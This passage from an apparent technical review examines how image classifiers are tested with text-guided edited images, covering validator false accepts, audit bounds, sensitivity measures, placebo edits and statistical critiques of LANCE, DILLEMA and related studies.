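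The validator's answers to the second question greatly overstated how many edits had been applied. When a model repainted the backgrounds of Waterbirds pictures, the validator judged that 92.5% of the edits had been applied, but a separate detector trained to recognise the backgrounds found the requested one in only 50.5%. The share was 53.4% among the edits the validator accepted, so filtering made almost no difference. Filtering helped far more on UrbanCars, where it raised the share from 49.0% to 78.5%. With InstructPix2Pix on Waterbirds, it lowered the share from 42.0% to 30.0%. This may be because an edit that changes nothing also leaves the bird unchanged, and so passes the first question.

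The first question also had problems. According to a pixel check, InstructPix2Pix redrew the car in 162 of 200 UrbanCars edits. The validator accepted 35 of those 162 and 8 of the other 38, about a fifth of each, so its decisions were almost unrelated to whether the car had been redrawn. However, the question was about the object and its class rather than its pixels, and a redrawn car is usually still a car.

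The validator did better when the editor protected the object. In a larger run on the bird and car datasets, the object had changed in 1.4% to 4.9% of rejected edits and in almost none of the accepted ones. The validator removed the few damaged images that remained, but most of the edits it rejected had an intact object.

### How often CLIP accepts a ruined image

Alavi also tested CLIP as a validator, but with a simpler rule than LANCE's. The validator accepted an edited image if CLIP had classified the original correctly and still gave the same label a probability of at least 0.5 on the edited image. A stricter version required 0.8 and let CLIP choose other descriptions, such as "random noise".

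One test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, and the other used Waterbirds-2S. Alavi built both datasets from separate parts, so a program could check whether an edit had damaged the animal.

| Dataset | Validator | Label-altering edits accepted | Intact edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | CLIP | 79.4% | 14.8% |
| Cats and dogs | Stricter CLIP | 55.6% | 36.3% |
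| Waterbirds-2S | CLIP | 92.2% | 3.5% |
| Waterbirds-2S | Stricter CLIP | 86.7% | 8.7% |

These figures describe a hard case, because the edits came from a neural network that Alavi trained to change a classifier's output while passing the CLIP check. On the cats and dogs, it learned to cover 70% to 99% of the picture with stripes and a green texture. No recognisable animal was left, but CLIP typically gave the original label a probability of 0.53 to 0.60, just enough to pass. CLIP was given only the labels "cat" and "dog", so one of them always got at least 0.5. A text-guided editor isn't designed to fool CLIP, so its bad edits should pass less often.

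The 79.4% and 92.2% are shares of the bad edits that pass, but a tester needs to know what share of the passing edits is bad. Alavi treats the two as the same when comparing these figures with a 15% limit on false accepts. The limit should instead be compared with the share of label-altering edits among the accepted edits from the adversarial networks that the method kept. That share was 56.6% on the cats and dogs and 47.1% on Waterbirds-2S, still far above the limit.

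With the stricter validator, those shares fell to 0.9% and 3.6%, although the validator still accepted more than half of the label-altering edits. Alavi had also changed the network so that it could no longer paint arbitrary patterns, and the changed network made few label-altering edits. The share of bad edits among the accepted ones depends on the editor as much as on the validator, so a tester can't apply the figure from one pipeline to another.

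Another weakness of CLIP as a judge is that it relies on some of the shortcuts under test. Alavi grouped the test pictures by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and measured CLIP's accuracy on the group where it did worst. This accuracy was 71.0% on Waterbirds and 70.4% on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds-2S, it was 73.6% with prompts about species, 46.3% with plain class names and 32.8% with prompts that mentioned habitats.

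### How much false accepts can change a result

Even an imperfect validator allows a useful conclusion if the tester knows how many accepted edits are invalid. Let $d$ be that share, and let $g$ be the flip rate, the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's prediction. If the flip rate is $v$ on valid edits and $b$ on invalid ones, then

$$g = (1-d)\,v + d\,b$$

The tester wants $v$ but doesn't know $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

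$$\frac{g-d}{1-d} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{g}{1-d}$$

Alavi proves the upper bound, and the lower bound follows from the same equation. If $d$ is larger than $g$, the lower bound is 0.

For example, suppose the prediction changes on $g = 12\%$ of accepted edits and $d = 5\%$ of those edits are invalid, which is about the share of LANCE's images in which human raters found the original label implausible. The flip rate on valid edits is then between 7.4% and 12.6%. Invalid edits could account for more than a third of the classifier's measured dependence on the attribute, but not all of it.

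The type of invalid edit suggests which bound is closer to the true value of $v$. If most invalid edits removed the labelled object, $b$ is high for a good classifier and $v$ is near the lower bound. If most changed nothing, $b$ is low and $v$ is near the upper bound.

Strictly, a false accept is an edit that altered the content relevant to the label. But someone measuring sensitivity to backgrounds should also count edits that leave the background unchanged as invalid, which can make $d$ very large. In the Waterbirds example, 47% of accepted edits lacked the requested background. With $g = 12\%$, the flip rate on valid edits could be anywhere from 0 to 23%.

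### Estimating the share of invalid edits

The usual way to estimate $d$ is a small audit, in which a person checks a random sample of accepted edits against the originals and their labels and counts the invalid ones. The person shouldn't know how the classifier responded, because that could influence their judgement. Each type of edit needs its own sample, since a validator may work well for colours and badly for backgrounds.

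A small sample can contain unusually few bad edits by chance, so Alavi uses an upper limit on $d$, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If none of 50 audited edits is bad, the 95% limit is 5.8%, because with $d = 5.8\%$ a sample of 50 would contain no bad edits only one time in 20. Alavi audits 50 edits of each type and drops the type if the limit exceeds 15%, which allows at most three bad edits.

The next table shows how this affects the example with $g = 12\%$ if 5% of the audited edits are always bad. It treats $g$ as exact, although $g$ also has a margin of error.

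| Edits audited | Invalid edits found | 95% upper limit on $d$ | Flip rate on valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 14.9% | 0% to 14.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 2.0% to 13.4% |
| 200 | 10 | 8.3% | 4.0% to 13.1% |

With 40 audited edits, the tester can't rule out that every flip came from an invalid edit. LANCE's raters judged only 50 images, so its 5% figure is not much more certain.

Inspecting the flips themselves is more efficient and removes the need to guess $b$. In a test with 1,000 accepted edits and 120 flips, a reviewer could check all 120, mixed with other pairs so that the reviewer can't tell which are flips. If 35 of them are invalid, 85 valid flips remain. If about 50 of the 1,000 edits are invalid overall, the flip rate on valid edits is 85 out of 950, or about 8.9%.

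None of Alavi's audits involved people. Where the images weren't built from separate parts, Alavi used two other models to check the edits: InternVL2.5, a vision-language model, and a version of CLIP applied only to the labelled object. The original plan was to flag an edit whenever CLIP no longer recognised the object, but CLIP also failed to recognise it in 2% to 14% of the unedited images, so the revised plan counted CLIP's answer only if the edit had changed it. These checks rarely flagged an intact bird or car, but missed about half of the redrawn ones in the comparison of editors. A tester who relies on such an audit will underestimate $d$, perhaps by half.

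An automatic audit can still catch serious problems. One of Alavi's classifiers detected blond hair in celebrity portraits and was known to rely on gender. Edits that changed the person's apparent gender affected its output, as expected. But the judges found that 11 of the 33 audited edits had also changed the hair colour or the person, so the audit dropped all edits of this type. They were poor evidence that the classifier relied on gender, even though it did.

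Audits matter even more if a developer trains a classifier on the edited images. Alavi trained one on bird pictures with randomised backgrounds and deliberately gave 5% of them a bird of the wrong class. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### A certificate, and the assumption behind it

Alavi turns the upper bound into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how often a classifier will be wrong on valid edited images. In slightly simplified form, it is

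$$\text{error on valid edits} \;\le\; \hat{e} + \varepsilon_1 + \max_t \frac{\hat{g}_t + \varepsilon_2}{1-\bar{d}_t}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the measured error on unedited photographs, $\hat{g}_t$ is the measured flip rate for edits of type $t$, and $\bar{d}_t$ is the upper limit on invalid edits from the audit. The reasoning is that a classifier can be wrong on an edited image only if it was already wrong on the original or its prediction changed. The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ allow for the limited number of images. Each term is about 4.5 percentage points with one type of edit, 1,000 images for each measurement and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time.

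These allowances help make the certificate loose. On Waterbirds-2S it held in all 20 cases Alavi checked, but it allowed error rates of 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured rates were 1.6% to 1.8%. It also requires fresh images, because a tester who has searched many edits for the ones that affect a classifier can't use the same images to measure the effect. It covers only single edits, so a limit for red cars and a limit for snow don't give a limit for red cars in snow.

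The guarantee also assumes that the photographs whose valid edits the validator accepts are representative of all the photographs. Alavi gives an extreme example of this assumption failing. If a validator accepts edits only of photographs that the classifier already gets wrong, and no edit changes a prediction, the classifier is wrong on every accepted image. But the flip rate is zero, so the certificate guarantees an error rate no higher than on ordinary photographs.

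### Failures that the validator removes

A more ordinary version of this problem arises when the validator and the classifier share a shortcut. On Waterbirds-2S, CLIP correctly classified only 78.5% of birds shown against the wrong kind of background. If an editor moves a water bird onto land and leaves the bird intact, CLIP may fail to recognise the bird and so may reject the edit. A classifier that relies on backgrounds would probably fail on the same image, but the tester would never see that failure.

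Suppose 120 of 1,000 valid edits change the classifier's prediction, a flip rate of 12%. If the validator rejects half of those 120 but only 5% of the other 880, it accepts 896 edits, including 60 flips, and the measured flip rate drops to 6.7%. Every accepted edit is valid, so an audit would find $d = 0$, and both bounds would equal 6.7% instead of the correct 12%.

A low overall rejection rate doesn't rule out the problem either. The validator in this example rejects only about 10% of valid edits. In the Waterbirds-2S test, CLIP rejected just 3.5% of the intact edits, but those could have been the ones that mattered. Making a validator stricter can make the problem worse, since the additional rejections may fall mainly on unusual pictures.

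LANCE's filters may also remove more images from some classes than from others. Its final test set contains many more edits of swimming caps than of hockey pucks. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the filters may have caused this difference, or that the language model may have produced more plausible changes for some classes. If the filters are responsible, some of the missing hockey pucks could be good edits that CLIP had difficulty recognising.

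An automatic validator can bias the test by rejecting valid edits that the classifier would get wrong. To check for this, a tester can audit a sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones, and run the classifier on the rejected edits that are valid. If the classifier fails on these more often than on the accepted edits, the validator has been removing failures from the test. Building the validator on a different model from the classifier may reduce the risk, but two models trained on similar photographs can still learn the same shortcut.

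## Measuring a classifier's sensitivity on edited ImageNet photographs

After a pipeline has made and filtered the edited images, the tester runs the classifier on each one and on the photograph it came from, then summarizes the paired outputs in a few numbers. A classifier can seem sensitive by one measure and unaffected by another, so the choice matters.

### Four ways to measure a change

The difference in accuracy is the share of edited images the classifier gets right minus the share of originals it gets right. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which its top answer changes. The absolute change in confidence, $\Delta p$, is how far its confidence in the true class moves in either direction.

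The fourth measure uses the raw scores, or logits, that a classifier computes before converting them into confidences. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$, and $y$ is the true class, the logit margin is

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The change in margin is $m(x') - m(x)$. With only two classes, the confidence in the true class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which makes it easy to compare the measures:

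| Margin before and after | Change in margin | $\Delta p$ | Flip | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 5 | −5 | 0.007 | No | No change |
| 1 → −1 | −2 | 0.46 | Yes | One lost |
| −1 → 1 | +2 | 0.46 | Yes | One gained |

The edit in the first row affects the classifier's scores the most, but only the margin shows it. Confidence can't rise above 1, so when a classifier is already very sure, its margin can still change a lot but its confidence can barely increase.

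The classifier changed its answer in the other two rows, but those changes cancel out in the accuracy. The flip rate counts both. It also counts a change from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

The margin's scale differs between classifiers. Doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles every margin without changing any predictions. Margins therefore work well for comparing edits on one classifier, but a tester has to rescale them before comparing two classifiers.

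In an experiment by Alavi, the result depended on the choice of measure. Alavi trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to tell cats from dogs. The training pictures contained eight artificial shortcuts that usually agreed with the label, including a patch in the corner, a colour tint and a border. A test based on the flip rate detected none of the eight in three of five training runs, while a test based on the margin detected all of them.

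The flip-rate test failed because the shortcuts were redundant. When one pointed to the wrong animal, the other seven outweighed it. Suppose the animal and each of the eight shortcuts add 1 to the margin, for a total of 9. Reversing one shortcut lowers the margin to 7, and the confidence falls from 0.9999 to 0.9991. The absolute change in confidence, the finer of LANCE's two measures, would also miss this shortcut.

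Real photographs can have the same problem. A picture of a dog sled may also contain huskies, harnesses and snow, and a classifier that uses all three may still predict the same label when an editor changes only one of them.

### LANCE's results

Prabhu and colleagues tested ResNet-50, CLIP and two other classifiers. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, and ConvNeXt is a more recent design from the same family as ResNet-50. The 15 classes came from Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of classes for which ImageNet classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. The results may therefore overstate the classifiers' sensitivity on ordinary ImageNet classes.

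The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy in percent. "Random word changes" are edits made by LANCE-R, the simpler version that replaces a random word in the caption.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Reconstructions | Random word changes | LANCE's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 / 95.83 | 79.86 / 96.18 | 78.81 / 92.25 | 74.01 / 92.96 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 / 97.74 | 85.42 / 97.57 | 81.91 / 95.61 | 79.00 / 94.24 |
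| ConvNeXt | 85.42 / 98.26 | 85.24 / 98.09 | 85.79 / 94.83 | 81.18 / 94.62 |
| CLIP | 56.25 / 86.98 | 55.90 / 87.67 | 50.13 / 83.46 | 48.27 / 84.38 |

On LANCE's edits, top-1 accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. On the reconstructions, top-1 accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points and top-5 accuracy by at most 0.7.

An unchanged accuracy can still hide equal numbers of gains and losses. The flip rate would show them, and the paper doesn't report it.

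The edited images are also much less like the originals than the reconstructions are. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images as encoded by a recognition network, and is 0 for identical sets. The FID from the originals was 13.6 for the reconstructions, 51.6 for the random word changes and 55.4 for LANCE's edits. Some of that distance comes from the requested changes, but a classifier that performs well on the reconstructions could still be reacting to traces of editing that the reconstructions don't have.

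LANCE's edits lowered every classifier's top-1 accuracy more than random word changes did, but lowered the top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50 and CLIP less. Prabhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so readers would need to work out whether these differences could be due to chance.

That requires the number of images in each set. Prabhu and colleagues report a base set of 750 photographs, 50 for each class, but their percentages don't fit that number. For example, 599 correct answers out of 750 would be 79.87%, not the reported 79.86%. The only total up to 750 that fits all eight percentages for the originals is 576. The percentages for the edited images fit 387 images with random word changes and 781 with LANCE's edits, and the paper also gives 781 for the latter. Prabhu and colleagues may have counted only photographs with at least one surviving edit, but they don't explain the difference.

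The two kinds of edit differ in top-5 accuracy by 0.7 points for ResNet-50 and 0.9 for CLIP. The 95% margins of error are roughly 3.2 and 4.5 points, so the reversal means little. The top-1 comparison is also weaker than it looks, because LANCE's lead over random changes exceeds the margin of error only for ConvNeXt, and only slightly. The main evidence that a trained language model proposes more damaging edits than random word replacement is therefore that the difference has the same direction for all four classifiers, but these results aren't independent because the classifiers saw the same images.

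### Which edits moved the classifiers most

Prabhu and colleagues also averaged $\Delta p$ for each type of edit. Background edits had the largest effect on confidence, followed by domain changes, such as turning a photograph into a painting.

Background edits also fail more often than any other type, which should have lowered their average, and are the most likely to redraw the labelled object, which would raise it. Readers can't tell from the ranking alone which error affects the average more.

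ResNet-50 was the most sensitive classifier by $\Delta p$, but CLIP lost the most top-1 accuracy. The two measures can rank classifiers differently because $\Delta p$ depends partly on how a classifier spreads its confidence. A classifier that usually gives confidences close to 0 or 1 will show larger changes when its answer flips than one that spreads its confidence over many classes.

To look for more specific weaknesses, LANCE groups similar edits. It uses CLIP to embed the words before and after each edit and measures the distance between the two embeddings. It then sorts the edits into five clusters with k-means, which starts with five centres, assigns each edit to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its edits, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The tester then looks at the clusters with the highest average $\Delta p$ and works out what their edits have in common.

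The paper describes the distance as an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the method literally does this, each edit gets a single number, and clustering would group edits by size rather than meaning. A change from "green" to "red" could end up in the same cluster as a change from "photo" to "painting". But the published clusters have recognisable themes, so the method probably keeps the differences separate instead of adding them up.

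For ResNet-50, Prabhu and colleagues describe clusters for three classes:

- **Howler monkey:** confidence depended strongly on the colour of the background. An existing diagnostic dataset supports this finding.
- **Sunglasses:** confidence depended on the domain, and fell when a photograph became a painting.
- **Seat belt:** confidence depended on the type of vehicle, although the change was barely visible in the pictures.

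The dependence of "dog sled" on the breed of dog is their main example of something that ordinary test sets don't reveal.

The seat belt result is the hardest to interpret. If the vehicle hardly changed, the classifier may be extremely sensitive to the vehicle, or the editor may have altered something else, such as the belt. Single examples in the paper raise a similar doubt. In one, ResNet-50 recognised a seat belt less confidently after its buckle went from silver to gold. Prabhu and colleagues caution that more images must be tested before concluding from such examples that the classifier has a systematic bias.

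In a wider test of the sunglasses finding, photographs from all 15 classes were turned into paintings. ResNet-50's accuracy fell for every class except "baseball player", often by a lot. This makes the effect more credible, but the classifier seems to have trouble with paintings in general, so the effect may not be specific to sunglasses.

A later paper, *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (2024), also made edited images from Hard ImageNet. For three classifiers, top-5 accuracy fell from 80–84% to 40–48% on howler monkeys and by 14 to 21 points on dog sleds. These drops are consistent with the classes that LANCE found to be weak, but a drop for a whole class doesn't show which attribute caused it.

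### Comparing each edited image with its own original

LANCE's accuracy difference compares a classifier's average over all edited images with its average over all originals. Some photographs led to several edited images and others to few or none, so the two averages can differ even if no edit has any effect.

Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of swimming caps and 90% of hockey pucks. On equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75%. If nine out of ten edited images show swimming caps, its accuracy on them will be 63% even if the edits are harmless. These figures are invented, but LANCE did produce many more edits of swimming caps than of hockey pucks, and swimming caps were among the classes on which the classifiers did worst after editing.

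A paired comparison avoids the problem by matching every edited image $x'_i$ with its own original $x_i$. Let $a$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $b$ pairs go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the average change over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x'_i) - a(x_i)\big] = \frac{c-b}{n}$$

A photograph with six edits now counts six times on both sides, so an uneven mix of classes can't create a difference.

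Pairing also tends to reduce the margin of error, because pairs with the same result before and after the edit add little noise. If 80 of LANCE's 781 pairs went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 5.9 points, with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points. The margin would be about 4.5 points if the originals and edited images were treated as unrelated samples. The 2.6-point margin is too small if many pairs share a photograph, since one easily misread photograph can then produce several changes from right to wrong.

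Pairing doesn't correct false labels, so in the worst case the 5% of edits with doubtful labels could account for about 4.0 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 lost, 4.3 of ViT-B's 6.4, all of ConvNeXt's 4.2, and 2.8 of CLIP's 8.0. ConvNeXt's drop alone is therefore not good evidence that it relies on anything it shouldn't.

### An independent run of LANCE

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, ran LANCE's published code on 1,000 photographs from 500 ImageNet classes, instructing it to replace the backgrounds. The average top-1 accuracy of seven classifiers fell from 97.7% to 85.4%.

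They then masked the background in both the original and edited images, leaving only the object visible. If LANCE had changed only the background, the masked originals and edits would have been almost the same. But accuracy fell from 84.4% on the masked originals to 71.6% on the masked edits. This 12.8-point drop is as large as the one with the backgrounds visible, so changes to the object could explain the entire effect.

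There are some reasons for caution. LANCE's background edits include weather, and fog or snow should alter the object too. If Malik and colleagues used the original masks on the edited images, they would have cut off part of any object that had moved. They had also selected photographs that the seven classifiers they tested mostly got right. Accuracy on such photographs starts near its maximum, so any disturbance looks more harmful than it would on randomly chosen photographs.

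Even so, this is the strongest evidence against reading LANCE's background results as a measure of dependence on backgrounds. Prabhu and colleagues did not run this test, and the human raters' good scores for fidelity don't replace it. The test also takes little work for anyone who can outline the object, since it requires only a second run of the classifier and no new edits.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit, unlike a reconstruction, changes the picture, but in a way that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one snowy forest with another. It exposes the classifier to the same seams, softened textures and accidental redrawing as the real edit.

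If $x'$ is the real edit of a photograph and $x^0$ the placebo, the effect of the requested attribute on the margin is

$$\big[m(x) - m(x')\big] - \big[m(x) - m(x^0)\big] = m(x^0) - m(x')$$

The original photograph's margin cancels out, so the tester is comparing two edited images. The average difference between their margins shows whether the attribute pushes the classifier in one direction. To find an attribute that raises the margin on some photographs and lowers it on others, the tester can instead compare the average absolute changes in margin.

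Malik and colleagues ran a test that is close to a control. Their own editing tool keeps the object's pixels and repaints the rest of the photograph. When they gave it the photograph's original caption, the new background was supposed to match the old one, yet the same seven classifiers lost 6.6 points. The classifiers lost 14.3 points with a coloured background, so almost half of that loss could come from the repainting itself rather than the colour.

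Repainting can also make pictures easier to classify. When Malik and colleagues used only the class name as the caption, the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose by 4.2 points. They suggest this is because the diffusion model uses a CLIP text encoder. Comparing an edited image with the original photograph would mix this advantage with the effect of the new background. A placebo made with the same editor and a similar caption would have most of the same advantage.

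Alavi found that placebo edits need to be of the same kind as the edit being tested. The original plan compared each suspected shortcut with simple "null" edits, such as mirroring, cropping or slightly changing the colours of the picture. This comparison wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts, as well as 9 of 28 shortcuts that the classifier had already been trained to ignore. Replacing a background changes far more of the picture than a crop does, so it moved the margin more even when the new background was of the same type. When Alavi used placebos of the same kind as the edit, both error counts fell to zero, and all the shortcuts confirmed in the first round remained confirmed. Alavi made this change after seeing the errors, so it still needs a test on new data.

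The choice of pictures made the problem worse. Alavi had selected some pictures because the classifier was unusually confident about them and others because it was wrong or unsure. Extreme margins tend to become less extreme after any large edit.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the control into the definition of sensitivity. They test vision-language models, not ImageNet classifiers, with questions such as whether a certain object is in the picture. A model's reliance on a cue is

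$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control edit})$$

To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, the researchers erase an object and leave the things that usually accompany it. They ask the models whether the erased object is there, then ask about an unrelated object that is also absent. Both questions are about the same edited picture, so traces of the editing can't easily explain a difference between the answers. For two of the models, they also make placebo edits, which change the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object does.

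Mohammad and Younis then checked whether reliance predicts mistakes on unedited pictures. A model's reliance on pasted words predicted how often real stickers with misleading words would fool it. The rank correlation was 0.93 across nine models they had not used to design the score, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Reliance on the scene also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs. LANCE's results lack such a check. A simple one could be to collect photographs of sleds pulled by other breeds and test whether the classifiers that reacted most to the edits also make the most mistakes on these photographs.

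### Allowing for many comparisons

If a tester tries enough edits, some will seem to matter just by chance. If every class in LANCE's experiment has five clusters, there are 75 clusters with about ten edits each. Suppose $\Delta p$ has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every cluster. The cluster averages will still vary, and the highest will be around 0.34. A tester who looks only at the top clusters would see more than twice the usual sensitivity and could probably think of a reason for it.

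One remedy is a stricter statistical test. Alavi compares the average change in margin for each type of edit with that for the null edits, using Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{u}_e - \bar{u}_0}{\sqrt{s_e^2/n_e + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average absolute change in margin, $s$ is the standard deviation of the absolute changes, and $n$ is the number of images, for the real edits ($e$) and the null edits (0). The test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the real edit changes the margin no more than the null edits do.

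Alavi then applies Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each in turn with a limit, starting with the strictest. With five types of edit and an overall error rate of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.3, the first two are significant. The third is above its limit, so the procedure stops there. Without the correction, the third and fourth would also have been significant.

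Another remedy is to choose the edits on one set of photographs and measure their effect on another. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, does this with 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li cuts objects out of photographs and pastes them onto other backgrounds instead of using a text-guided editor, which makes the images less natural but leaves the objects unchanged.

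Li used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 ways to pair each kind of object with its own background. The hardest pairing included aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested the other classifiers on this pairing and on 200 random ones.

On the photographs used for the search, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings. But after adjusting for the number of pairings searched, the drop was too uncertain to count as evidence. On new photographs, accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. The search hadn't used these photographs, so it can't have inflated the 6.6-point drop. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of this drop.

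As a control, Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Of the 20 classifiers held back for testing, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on the second. A tester using language-specified edits could apply the same rule to reconstructions, though gains and losses in correct answers can cancel out.

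Li also calculated the margins of error by repeatedly resampling the photographs rather than the composites. Each photograph appeared in eight composites, so treating these as independent observations would have made the results look too certain. Margins of error for LANCE need to be calculated the same way whenever several edits come from one photograph.

### DILLEMA's error rates

Baresi and colleagues report that error rates were "more than 15 times higher" on DILLEMA's pictures than on the original test set, a much larger effect than LANCE's. The table shows where the number comes from.

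| Classifier | Errors on original images | Errors on DILLEMA's images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |
| Average | 3.1% | 47.0% |

Dividing 47.0 by 3.1 gives about 15. But the error rates on the original images are far too low to be ordinary ImageNet error rates. The 40 classifiers in Li's study have reported ImageNet accuracies between 63.1% and 88.9%, so even the best gets about 11% of images wrong. An error rate above 6.7% can't rise fifteenfold, because it would exceed 100%.

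Baresi and colleagues don't explain the low baseline. They may have used images from the classifiers' training set, or images that the classifiers mostly labeled correctly. In either case, the factor of 15 is large mainly because the baseline is low, so the 47% error rate on the new pictures is more informative.

The pattern of errors suggests that part of that 47% may come from regenerating the pictures and not from the new captions. The classifier got all five versions wrong for 33% of the photographs and all five right for 25%. If each version had an independent 47% chance of being misclassified, these figures would be about 2% and 4%, so the errors depend heavily on the original photograph. Some photographs may show objects that are hard to recognise once their original colours and textures are gone, regardless of the new caption.

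Some of the errors are also due to false labels, but the two human checks of DILLEMA's pictures gave inconsistent results. The label still applied to 299 of 300 random pictures, but to only 82.7% of those that ResNet-18 had misclassified. Since ResNet-18 misclassified 53.29% of all the pictures, a false-label rate of 17.3% among those would mean that at least 9% of all pictures had false labels. A random sample of 300 should then have contained about 28 false labels, but the raters found only one. Perhaps the raters answered different questions about the two samples, or were more suspicious of strange-looking pictures when they saw many of them.

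Baresi and colleagues correct for the invalid pictures by multiplying the 47.0% error rate by 0.827, which leaves 38.9%, still a high rate. The correction is reasonable, although it applies ResNet-18's share of valid pictures to all three classifiers.

They also retrained ResNet-18 on the original training data and DILLEMA's pictures. They report that accuracy rose by 52.27% on DILLEMA's pictures and by 20.19% on the original test set.

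The larger gain is weak evidence of robustness, because the paper says the retraining used the test cases and doesn't describe holding any of them out. If the gain is in percentage points, accuracy on these pictures rose from 46.7% to 99.0%, which is about what we would expect if the network had memorised them. A fair test would hold out all five versions of a photograph rather than just one, since they share the same outlines.

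The reported 20.19% gain on the original test set can't be relative to the baseline in the table. ResNet-18 classified 94.74% of the original images correctly in that baseline, so a 20.19% gain would raise its accuracy above 100%, whether the figure means percentage points or a relative increase. Baresi and colleagues must have measured the two results on different images or in different ways, so the paper doesn't establish how much the retraining helped.

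### Newer editors and classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LANCE's ImageNet experiment with an editor or classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The Hoffman Lab, which maintains LANCE's code, lists a larger version of Stable Diffusion and editing confined to a masked area among the features it hopes to add. Masked editing would address the redrawn objects that Malik and colleagues found.

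The closest recent work, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), varies the type of classifier. It tests classifiers built from diffusion models, which choose the label that lets the model reconstruct the picture best. Changing the background lowered their accuracy by 15 to 19 points. Removing it left them at 81.3%, still below their accuracy on the original pictures. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, reached 97.1% without backgrounds, almost the same as with them. The paper attributes the difference to the scoring method. A diffusion classifier has to reconstruct the whole picture, so errors in the background affect its choice of label even when the object is clear.

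*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses better editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to test vision-language models. In one example, the editor replaces seagulls with pigeons. Software then outlines the birds and accepts the image only if enough has changed inside the outline and little has changed outside it. In a test of an ImageNet classifier, the same check would catch many edits that fail or that alter the labelled object, as long as that object lies outside the area to be edited. Until someone tests ImageNet classifiers this way, LANCE's accuracy drops describe classifiers from 2023 and earlier, tested with an editor that often altered more than the background.

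## Edits of street scenes and chest X-rays

An ImageNet label describes a whole photograph, so it usually stays correct if an editor moves an object slightly or redraws its edges. Edits must be more precise when they are used to test a semantic segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Testers score the model against a map of the correct classes, and they reuse the original map after an edit because drawing a new one takes a lot of work. If the editor moves an outline, the map no longer matches the picture.

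The usual score is intersection over union. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to a class and $G$ the set that the map assigns to it, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average IoU over all classes. Suppose an editor moves a square object, 100 pixels wide, sideways by 5 pixels. If a model finds the moved square perfectly, its prediction overlaps the old map on 9,500 of the 10,500 pixels that either one covers. The IoU is 90.5%, so the test records a loss of 9.5 points although the model made no mistake.

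Chest X-rays can show a disease and its treatment together. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. To test for this, an editor has to remove the collapse and leave the drain. But an editor trained on similar X-rays may remove both. A classifier that relies on the drain would then return "no pneumothorax" and appear to pass the test.

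Removing a disease from a chest X-ray changes the correct label, so a classifier fails this test if it keeps its answer. An edit that has no effect therefore makes the classifier look worse than it is, whereas in a label-preserving test like LANCE's it makes the classifier look better.

### Keeping an edit inside an outline

*Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline that begins much like LANCE. BLIP-2 captions a photograph, GPT-3.5 turbo changes an attribute in the caption, and Stable Diffusion generates the edited image, using features recovered from the original by inversion. But attention maps locate objects only roughly, so recolouring an object also slightly changes the background next to it.

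The segmentation map already marks the object's exact pixels, so the pipeline uses it as a mask to correct the attention weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top + R \odot \phi(S')}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

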